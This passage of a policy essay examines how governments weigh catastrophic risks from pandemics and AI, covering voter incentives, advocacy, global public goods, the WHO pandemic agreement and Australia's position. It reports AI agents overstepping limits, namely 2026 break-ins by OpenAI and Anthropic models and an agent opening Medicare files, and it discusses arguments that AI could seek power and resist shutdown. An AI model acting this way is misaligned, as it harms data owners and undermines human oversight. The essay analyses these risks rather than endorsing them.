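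Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more with the information, although the others probably need it more. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy also engaged more, so advocates may do best by approaching them before they gain that experience.

### What voters reward

Politicians also have to think about what wins elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in American counties at the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They followed each county over time so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the result.

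Relief spending won votes, but spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on them. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share in the county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Only payments made directly to individuals had this effect. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

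Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage over the next four-year election cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar. Some of the benefit continues into later cycles. To value all of it, they assumed that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that the protection wears out at 6% a year:

total value of $1 = $7.37 ÷ (1.04⁴ × 1.06⁴ − 1) ≈ $15

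The estimate is an average for projects that the government chose to fund. If officials had already picked the best ones, the next dollar would achieve less. The estimate also comes mostly from floods, storms and other hazards that recur often enough to measure, so it doesn't apply directly to pandemics or AI.

Posner argued that politicians neglect catastrophic risks because they leave office before the benefits of prevention arrive. Healy and Malhotra found that even prevention projects begun and finished within one presidential term earned no votes, which suggests that timing is not the main problem. The form of the spending may matter more, since a farmer is more likely to notice a cheque for a lost crop than a flood that did not happen.

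Voters may still want prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked people about this directly, using varied wording and open-ended questions. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up in 2023, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Given a choice, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief. Most also wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes. The researchers found support for their conclusion in election results.

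In a 2023 survey, people divided $100 million between disaster relief and preparedness. The median answer gave 52% to relief and 48% to preparedness. Preparedness received only about 6% of federal disaster spending in Healy and Malhotra's figures, so the survey has been reinterpreted as evidence that the typical respondent wanted preparedness to get a much larger share.

Both findings can be right. *Prevention or relief?*, an experiment with a fictional town threatened by flooding, starts from the possibility that voters reward relief only because they are more aware of it than of preparedness. If so, spending on preparedness is less politically risky than politicians may think, but they would have to tell voters about it to get any credit.

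### The distraction hypothesis

Critics of Britain's AI policy said that talk of extinction distracted from harms such as biased decisions. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that took the same view, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Between February and June 2024, participants read five news headlines and opening lines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

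Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and participants in every group thought these harms more likely than catastrophe. In the second study, however, headlines about existential risk lowered the rated seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest study.

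This is good evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which frightening people about one danger makes them forget another. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a member of the public can worry about two things at once, but a minister cannot spend the same afternoon or the same money on both. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions just after a single reading, and they aimed none of their experiments at officials.

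Another version of the criticism is that the stories people tell about AI narrow the remedies they consider. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three sources: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to destroy humanity unless governments stop it; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present injustice. They argue that existential-risk advocates favour centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile. Their close reading shows what the texts have in common, but they did not test whether reading one changed any official's decisions.

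Concern about AI's present harms was also hard to turn into policy before existential risk became prominent. Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that early American policy documents on AI often mentioned ethics but seldom translated these concerns into specific measures. He suggests that the available remedies were hard to carry out or unacceptable to policymakers, and that agencies lacked the necessary powers. Removing extinction from the discussion would not solve those problems.

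### When an issue acquires a party

An argument that persuades both parties one year may persuade only one the next. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this in *How New Issues Become Polarized* by surveying American state legislators from late 2021 to early 2022 and examining four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They invited 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole but had slightly more Republicans. Those who answered may still have known or cared more about AI than those who did not, which a match on party and other basic characteristics cannot rule out.

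The survey and the debates both showed broad support across parties for early regulation. Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn such an issue partisan:

- how people define the problem, for instance as racial bias or as competition with China;
- which remedy they propose, since a study group offends fewer people than a ban;
- who speaks for it, because legislators may trust an academic from outside politics more than a group tied to one party;
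- which existing policy field it joins, such as policing or consumer protection, where the parties already have fixed positions.

Sponsors of early bills could choose a policy field where agreement was easier, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". The tactic became harder to use as lobbyists organised and bills contained stronger remedies. Because the case studies covered only laws that passed, they cannot show how often it failed.

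The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes resembles the tactic of moving an issue to where it will be better received. Britain's institute dropped its work on bias in the process, so advocates who use this tactic may have to give up part of their issue.

### Briefings, fellows, letters and exercises

Advocates mostly use methods that nobody has tested as carefully as the 2021 emails. The simplest is to ask for a meeting. ControlAI, which drafted Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, reported in May 2025 that its staff had met more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures in about six months, and had found that few were up to date on AI or its risks. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

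The legislators' signatures supporting the campaign are public, but the claim that briefings produced them comes from ControlAI itself. Legislators who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who decline, and there was no comparison group. A backbencher also risks little by backing a campaign. A year later Britain still had no law of the kind the campaign sought, though the campaign may have made one easier to pass.

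*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that briefs officials, makes the general case for this work. It describes four stages in which a policymaker learns that serious people are worried, becomes convinced, starts to work on the problem, and accepts some political sacrifice to do so. By the writer's count, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, but only about three have reached the last stage. The writer also estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. These are one advocate's estimates, and the writer admits to having an interest in the conclusion.

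The essay's evidence on persuasion is less encouraging than its conclusion. It cites research on deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold ten-minute personal conversations on doorsteps. The conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from "somewhat opposed" to slightly less opposed. The writer infers that one meeting with a busy official will achieve almost nothing and that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from different people. That is plausible, but it also means that the number of meetings is a poor measure of success.

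Advocates disagree about how bluntly to describe catastrophic risks. About ten organisations named no specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation, because they feared that officials would stop reading. The writer's think tank refused to sign and sent its own submission. It also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found "cyber" in 518, biological risk in 32 and "takeover" in one. An official told Nathan and Hyams that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" frightened senior leaders, which gives the cautious groups some support. ControlAI's experience suggests that at least some legislators will listen to blunt warnings.

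Placing specialists inside government is a slower way to persuade policymakers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service now does the same with specialists in AI and biosecurity. A fellow can draft questions for a hearing, explain a technical report at short notice, and notice when a few words in a bill would make a difference. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience used a part-time secondment in the same way. The evidence for this method consists mostly of examples, and offices that request an AI specialist are likely to be interested in AI already, which makes the specialist's influence hard to isolate.

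Open letters are quicker and more public. They show politicians that eminent people share a concern, and they give journalists a story. Whether public attention then influences legislators depends on the subject. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public messages about AI on Twitter from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. When the public talked more about AI in general, or about its economic effects, Congress tended to do so afterwards, but this was not true of its ethical effects. This timing is only weak evidence that the public influenced Congress, and tweets are a poor measure of serious work. Ethical arguments did well in direct emails but badly in general public conversation, perhaps because the emails came from an organisation offering help.

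CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians, and more strongly to politically engaged partisans in their state. A campaign that reaches a party's active supporters may therefore achieve more than one that slightly raises concern among everyone.

Exercises let officials experience a failure without a real disaster. The best-known American example is Dark Winter, held in June 2001 by Johns Hopkins University and three other organisations. Former officials played members of the National Security Council facing a smallpox attack, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president, and quickly ran short of vaccine. Nunn described the experience to Congress, and organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney that September. In November, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters,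 the government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine, having already ordered 40 million in 2000. The exercise probably helped officials see how large the shortage was, but the urgency and money came from the attacks.

Britain's Exercise Cygnus shows the limits of pandemic simulations. It convinced participants that the country was not ready, but it gave none of them the staff or budget to fix the problem.

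### Buying attention

Most of these methods cost money, and in AI much of that money has come from a few donors. In October 2023, POLITICO reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for Horizon fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies that were working on AI. Critics said a billionaire's foundation was choosing which dangers Congress worried about. Horizon describes itself as non-partisan and says it does not direct its fellows' policy work.

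The objection is more serious when advocates follow the advice to repeat a message through many voices. An official who hears the same warning from a fellow, a think tank, a university and an open letter may take it as four independent judgements. If one donor supports all four, they may be closer to a single judgement. This can happen even when everyone involved is sincere, since a funder need only choose whom to support among people who already hold different views.

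Advocates reply that companies get far more attention from policymakers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory of 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. By the essay's count, American AI governance also has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, which means that much of the donors' money has gone into papers that few officials read.

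The reply shows that donors are not drowning out the companies, and that without the donors, ministers might hear mostly from firms with a product to sell. It does not show that the donors have chosen the right risk to focus on. An official can deal with part of the problem by asking advisers who pays them and checking whether anyone outside the network agrees with them, but still has to judge whether the argument is sound.

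### The argument from power-seeking

The most influential argument that AI could escape human control is that almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more power. A system told to cure a disease or make money would do better with more computers, more funds and nobody able to switch it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out the fuller argument in 2021 as six claims about the period before 2070:

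1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building systems with the right goals is much harder than building ones with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the second kind seek power over people in damaging ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost control.
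6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He later raised his total from 5% to more than 10%. All the figures are personal judgements.

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the central step in the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The first, which he accepts, is that power would help with many goals. The second is that intelligent agents will therefore tend to pursue power. The third, which the argument needs, is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it,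 because he also cares about other people and the law. A defender of the argument has to show that AI systems would lack any comparable restraint.

The usual evidence is that systems learn the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples come from simple systems and involve small errors. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up research and explained why this would be wrong. He is also unconvinced by mathematical proofs that most possible goals favour keeping one's options open. One problem with such proofs is that developers do not pick goals at random.

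Thorstad's opponents have at least two good answers. One is that a model can describe the right conduct and then behave differently when it has a task to finish. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are evidence of agents overstepping limits in pursuit of a task, but not of an attempt to rule the world, so the break-ins support Thorstad's second claim much more than his third. Another answer is that Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that some systems seek power, so one of them could still cause a disaster even if Thorstad is right about most intelligent agents.

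A government can act without believing the whole argument. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If a sceptic thought Carlsmith's third and fourth steps were each ten times less likely than Carlsmith does, the overall probability of catastrophe would fall to about 1 in 2,000. That would still justify paying for tests and incident reports, but it would be a much weaker reason to halt an industry. Officials would still need some evidence to choose which improbable disasters to prepare for, since, as Wiener pointed out, they cannot prepare for them all.

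### Strong evidence and slow budgets

Someone who warns of a pandemic can offer several kinds of evidence that someone who warns of runaway AI cannot.

| An official's question | Severe pandemic | AI beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Has it happened? | Yes, several times since 1918 | No, though AI agents have broken into computer systems |
| How likely is it? | Britain's register says 5% to 25% over five years, partly from past frequency | Personal estimates; RAND declined to give a figure |
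| How would it happen? | Scientists understand infection and can model its spread | Specialists dispute several steps |
| What would money buy? | Vaccine, tests, protective equipment and trained staff | Model tests and better security, but no proven way to control much more capable systems |

The main evidence on AI risk consists of test results, incidents, expert opinion and reasoning. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%, but the researchers had no record of similar events on which to base their estimates.

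*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where experts disagree, using 1,943 conclusions and the reasons for them, which AI models extracted from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers. On existential risk, the study compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist and pioneer of modern AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both think extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be their real ones. But if the pattern holds more widely, better facts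 about today's models will not settle the argument quickly.

Pandemic preparedness has lacked steady budgets, even though the evidence for pandemic risk is stronger than the evidence for AI catastrophe. Britain set up an AI institute within a year of ChatGPT's release, but its follow-up to Cygnus, a 2016 pandemic exercise, had stalled before Covid-19. AI got the faster response because it was new and visible, while the warning about pandemics was familiar. In the 1976 swine flu scare, a deadline and the fear of blame also influenced President Ford more than the odds of a pandemic, which CDC's advisers never gave him.

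Evidence seems to affect which part of a risk governments act on. Trump's order of June 2026 covers only cyberattacks, the AI danger for which officials had the most test results and could see the clearest use. Self-interest may also explain this focus, since the agencies that would run the tests also defend government networks. However, on the weekend of the cyberattack on Britain's benefits services, Andy Burnham took up his scientists' warning about losing control of AI, for which they had less evidence.

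## What one national government can do alone

A government that accepts a warning must still decide how much it can do alone, because a dangerous virus or AI model is unlikely to affect only one country. A single country can pay for the vaccine that ends a pandemic. But it can't contain an outbreak that a distant health ministry fails to notice, and it may gain little from slowing its own AI companies if a rival carries on.

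### Preparedness as a public good

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop non-payers from using. National defence is the standard example. Because people can enjoy such goods for free, too few pay for them voluntarily. Within a country, the government solves this by taxing everyone, but Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* points out that there is no world government to tax the world's nearly 200 states.

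Some parts of pandemic preparedness are global public goods. When South Korea contains an outbreak, Japan is safer too and pays nothing. Other parts, such as a stock of masks, mostly protect the country that pays for them, so a government has selfish reasons to fund them. Governments have less reason to fund measures that mostly benefit foreigners.

Suppose a country would bear 3% of the world's losses from a pandemic, and its health ministry proposes a programme that would cost $1 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected losses worldwide. The country's own share of that benefit would be about $300 million, which is less than the programme would cost.

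benefit at home = 3% × $10 billion = $0.3 billion

A treasury that counts only benefits to its own citizens will refuse to spend $1 billion on a programme that would save them $300 million, even though it would save the world $10 billion. Only a country that bears at least 10% of the losses would recover the cost of funding the programme alone. If countries that together bear 40% of the losses split the cost in proportion, the country in this example would pay $75 million for its $300 million benefit. But each country in the group would gain more if the others funded the programme without it.

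### Whose effort counts

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that global public goods differ in whose effort determines the result. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduced his five types and applied some of them to AI. One type, "aggregate effort", covers problems such as climate change, where the result depends on total emissions. The other four fit pandemics and AI more closely.

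| Type | The result depends on | Pandemic measure | AI measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The country or group that does most | Developing a vaccine | Discovering how to control very capable models |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Detecting and containing outbreaks | Protecting model weights from theft |
| Mutual restraint | What countries refrain from doing | Not making biological weapons | Not racing ahead of safety work |
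| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Reporting cases in the same way | Using the same tests |

A government can do the most alone when one country's effort is enough to solve the problem. Any large country would have reason to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, even if no other country helped. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book, adds that countries still tend to do too little to address such problems, because each leader would prefer another capable country to pay.

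A vaccine is only partly a "single best effort" good, the type that one country can provide for everyone. Once scientists have shown that a design works, the knowledge can benefit everyone, but a dose given in London can't also be given in Lagos, and patents can restrict the knowledge. UNDP's *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024), a chapter of a United Nations report, argues that what counts as a global public good is often a matter of choice. AI Impacts also classed technical AI safety as a single best effort, since one country's researchers could find a solution for everybody, but the solution would protect people only if every developer of dangerous models used it.

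Smallpox was a weakest-link problem. When the worldwide campaign against it began, the disease killed more than a million people a year, nearly all in poor countries. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. Rich countries gained too, because they could stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous. For a problem like this, a government may protect its own people best by spending money abroad. Less than 4% of Bush's 2005 pandemic funding request was for such spending. In AI, the weak link may be a single company with poor security, which could lose its model weights to thieves however careful its competitors were.

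Mutual restraint is the hardest to arrange because each country may gain by breaking it. AI Impacts warned of a race in which governments cut safety work because they expect a rival to win a decisive advantage. It hoped for a norm like the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945. That taboo arose partly because governments understood how bad a nuclear war would be, and they don't yet agree as much on how dangerous AI is.

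Anomaly's main criticism of Barrett also applies here. Barrett treated bans on some kinds of cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, though it was far from clear that most people wanted them. Anomaly thinks the concept covers only outcomes that people recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments. Avoiding a pandemic is such an outcome, but slower AI progress isn't, because someone who thinks the danger is small and the medical benefits are large would count it as a loss.

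### Pausing alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates two rival countries to examine what restraint by one of them would achieve. If both race at full speed, the probability of catastrophe in the model is 80%. It falls to 29% if only the leading country pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause for 12 months. In the model, pausing alone reduces the risk almost as much as pausing together, which contradicts the common objection that a unilateral pause achieves nothing.

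But the leading country can't pause for longer than 12 months without being overtaken. Two countries that trust each other can, and a joint pause of 24 months cuts the probability to 7%. That figure assumes that the danger ends for everyone once the first country has got safely through its period of rapid AI progress. If the second country still has to go through its own dangerous period, the same pause leaves the probability at 79%.

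These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They are more useful for showing that a government would need to know, before it paused alone, how far ahead it is and whether its success would make its rival's systems any safer, and American officials can't be sure of either.

Rival countries can cooperate on AI safety without agreeing to pause AI development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda drawn up by scientists from several countries, argues that competitors gain from sharing some safety work, such as risk evaluations, standards for managing risk, and ways to verify that others are keeping an agreement. The US-China dialogue could cover some of this work without either country slowing down.

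### The case for paying anyway

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States has enough reason to reduce catastrophic risks even if it ignores the benefits to people abroad. They also avoid relying on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future should be a priority. Appealing to vast numbers of future people could justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and they think no democracy would accept that. They rely instead on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

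Their calculation has four steps:

1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) combine to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade.
2. They propose a ten-year programme of prototype vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
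3. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average, since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine and the country has about 330 million.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might arrive only after ten years, they reduce it by 7% a year.

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

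The programme would therefore be worth more than it costs, and about 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures for this estimate. With the department's main value of $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more likely, the benefits would be over twenty times the cost.

The main objection is to the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend it fully. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This makes the estimate easier to picture but gives no new reason to believe it.

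On the cautious figures, the programme must cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even, so it would fail if it achieved only half the assumed cut of 0.1 points. Half would still be enough with the higher value of life and the 3% rate. It would be a bigger problem if the total risk were smaller than Ord thinks. The assumed cut is about a twentieth of his total. If the total were ten times lower and the programme still removed a twentieth of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion, or $160 billion on the more generous figures, well short of the $400 billion cost.

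The case for spending on pandemics is stronger because it can draw on evidence from a disaster that has happened. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, and their pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion. If such pandemics come once a century, the measures would need to prevent only one in five to achieve that reduction. Officials can at least compare that figure with what vaccines and early detection achieved in past outbreaks.

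The argument is also stronger for a large country than a small one. By the same method, a country of 27 million people would gain only about $53 billion from the same reduction in risk, so it could not justify paying for the programme alone. Shulman and Thornley accept this reasoning for larger projects. They say that spending $1 trillion to reduce risk by the same 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

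### Can anyone measure leadership?

A good ranking of countries' preparedness should predict which of them will suffer least in an outbreak. The best-known attempt is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, on their health systems, and on related matters such as political stability. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but within a few months both were among the rich countries worst hit by Covid-19.

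*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the Index with their deaths per million up to July 1, 2020. If an index of preparedness is useful, higher scores should go with fewer deaths, giving a clearly negative correlation on a scale from −1 to 1. The study found a correlation of 0.31, which is weak and in the wrong direction. A separate system of evaluations organised by the WHO did no better, at 0.37. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that the Index failed its first real test in most of the published studies.

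Those early comparisons were flawed because the virus reached well-connected countries first and July 2020 was too soon to compare final results. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain for longer. The correlation between preparedness score and death rate was 0.52 early in the pandemic. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates. Vaccines had arrived by then, and countries with high scores may have been better at buying and distributing them.

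Rich countries also have more old people, whom Covid-19 killed at much higher rates, and they count deaths more thoroughly. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that countries with higher preparedness scores recorded more of their infections and deaths. It cites an estimate that true deaths worldwide were at least three times the reported number. A country with few laboratories can appear to have done well because people died without being tested.

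In a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health*, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both problems by using excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal period) and allowing for differences in age. Countries with higher scores then tended to have lower mortality. Several of the researchers had a stake in the result because they worked for organisations that had produced the Index, but their corrections were reasonable.

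The Index therefore seems to measure something real about preparedness across the world as a whole, but a government can learn little from it about how it will perform against its neighbours. New Zealand ranked 35th but had one of the lowest death rates of any rich country. An index can record what a country has before an emergency but not whether its leaders will use it, and leaders in Britain and the United States were slow to do so.

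An inventory of a country's pandemic preparations may also list the wrong things. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a study of 20 countries by the PRIME Commission, a group of experts coordinated by the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet*. The commission found that many governments had technical plans that failed people in crowded housing or insecure work. In Indonesia, people without a national identity number couldn't get vaccinated, and in Peru, emergency payments didn't reach domestic workers. Countries with universal health care, social protection and trusted institutions did better, including New Zealand, South Korea, Finland and Bhutan. These case studies can't separate the effect of sick pay from that of geography or timing. But a government can provide sick pay and access to a doctor without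 other countries' agreement, and most of the benefit goes to its own population.

### The pandemic treaty's missing annex

Governments have tried to write a treaty for the part of preparedness that depends on the least prepared country. The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member countries vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Its central provision, that countries share pathogen samples in return for access to vaccines, responds to an old grievance. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford. Governments agreed to a similar exchange for influenza in 2011, and the new agreement would extend it to other pathogens.

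Under the WHO's planned pandemic pathogen deal, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would receive some of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies developed from them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to offer the WHO 20% of what they were producing, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the WHO. The manufacturers would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

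Governments left the details of pathogen access and benefit sharing under the WHO Pandemic Agreement to an annex, which they were supposed to finish by May 2026. They missed the deadline and gave themselves another year. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that no country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is adopted. When a ninth round of talks ended on November 13, member states repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators will meet three more times before then.

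Countries disagree about how to enforce the exchange of pathogen samples for vaccines. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want researchers and companies to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody could then tell which company owed them vaccines. A scientific argument for anonymity is that contracts and registration could delay researchers in the first days of an outbreak, when speed matters most. But without enforcement, countries that share their samples would rely on goodwill, and in 2021 rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses for themselves.

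Barrett's work suggests that trade sanctions against countries that stay out could make a treaty stronger. Anomaly recounts how Barrett compared the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Countries that stayed out of Montreal faced the threat of trade sanctions, while Kyoto set limits only for the 38 wealthiest countries. Anomaly adds that Montreal also had an easier task, because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals it restricted. The Pandemic Agreement has no comparable sanctions, so its members bargain mainly with access to pathogens.

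### Without the United States

The agreement will also have to work without the United States, the largest producer of new medicines. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the country to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on January 22, 2026. He argued that the organisation had mishandled Covid-19, given in to political pressure from its members and charged the United States far more than China. The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

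An American company might still be able to sign a contract with the WHO, depending on how the annex defines a participating manufacturer, but the US government would have no duty under the agreement to let the doses leave the country in an emergency. The administration has made separate health agreements with several African governments, which may give it some of the outbreak information it used to get through the WHO. These won't help if the next disease appears in a country that hasn't signed one.

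Other governments have not moved quickly to fill the gap. Before a United Nations meeting on pandemics in September 2026, Cullinan reported that many leaders had little interest in the subject and that the draft declaration contained few practical plans.

### A network of testers

AI has a network of government institutes but no treaty of this kind. After the Bletchley summit, nine countries and the European Union agreed to connect their testing bodies, and they held their first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The nine countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China did not join. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name.

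The network mostly deals with what Barrett calls coordination, which is one of the easier kinds of cooperation because nobody gains from cheating. Several institutes have run the same tests on the same model to compare results, and found that small differences in method could change a score. A small institute can also save money by using tests that a larger one has designed.

Institutes that share testing methods still need access to models. For an early joint exercise, they used one of Meta's open-weight models, which they could test without special permission. The most capable closed models belong to American companies, and even Britain's institute temporarily lost access to new ones in 2026. Smaller members had less leverage to negotiate access.

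### Australia's position

Like most developed countries, Australia has a rich government, capable scientists and no frontier AI developer. In 2020 it closed its borders and kept Covid-19 deaths low, but it had no national agency for disease control. The Labor Party promised one before it won the 2022 election. An interim centre opened inside the health department in January 2024. An official inquiry into the pandemic response supported making it permanent, and the Australian Centre for Disease Control became an independent statutory agency on January 1, 2026.

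The centre can gather data, publish its advice and warn the rest of the country when one state has an outbreak. The states still run the hospitals and hold most of the emergency powers. Even so, nearly everything on this list is within Australia's own control. Moderna's factory in Melbourne can also make mRNA vaccines, although the American company owns the technology.

Australia has far less control over AI. In November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute with funding of A$29.9 million, which is less than the British institute spends in a year. The government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a general AI act. The institute can study models, advise ministers and take part in the network's tests, but none of the companies it most needs to understand builds its models in Australia.

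An OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and an inquiry followed. Australian investigators are well placed to examine how the agent could reach the files and whether officials had protected them properly. The government can then repair its systems and restrict what outside agents may connect to. But to learn why the agent behaved as it did, investigators need OpenAI to give them access to its records and engineers, which are mostly in the United States.

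Australia has some influence over foreign companies. Its privacy law applies to those that do business in the country and allows fines of A$50 million or more for serious breaches, though a fine comes only after the harm is done. The government could also refuse to buy AI services from any developer that doesn't promise to report incidents to it promptly. Australia, with 27 million people, is a small customer, so this condition would have more effect if Canada, Japan and South Korea adopted it too. Otherwise Australia may have to depend on the US government for the information. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report serious incidents to American officials, who would then decide what to share with Australia.
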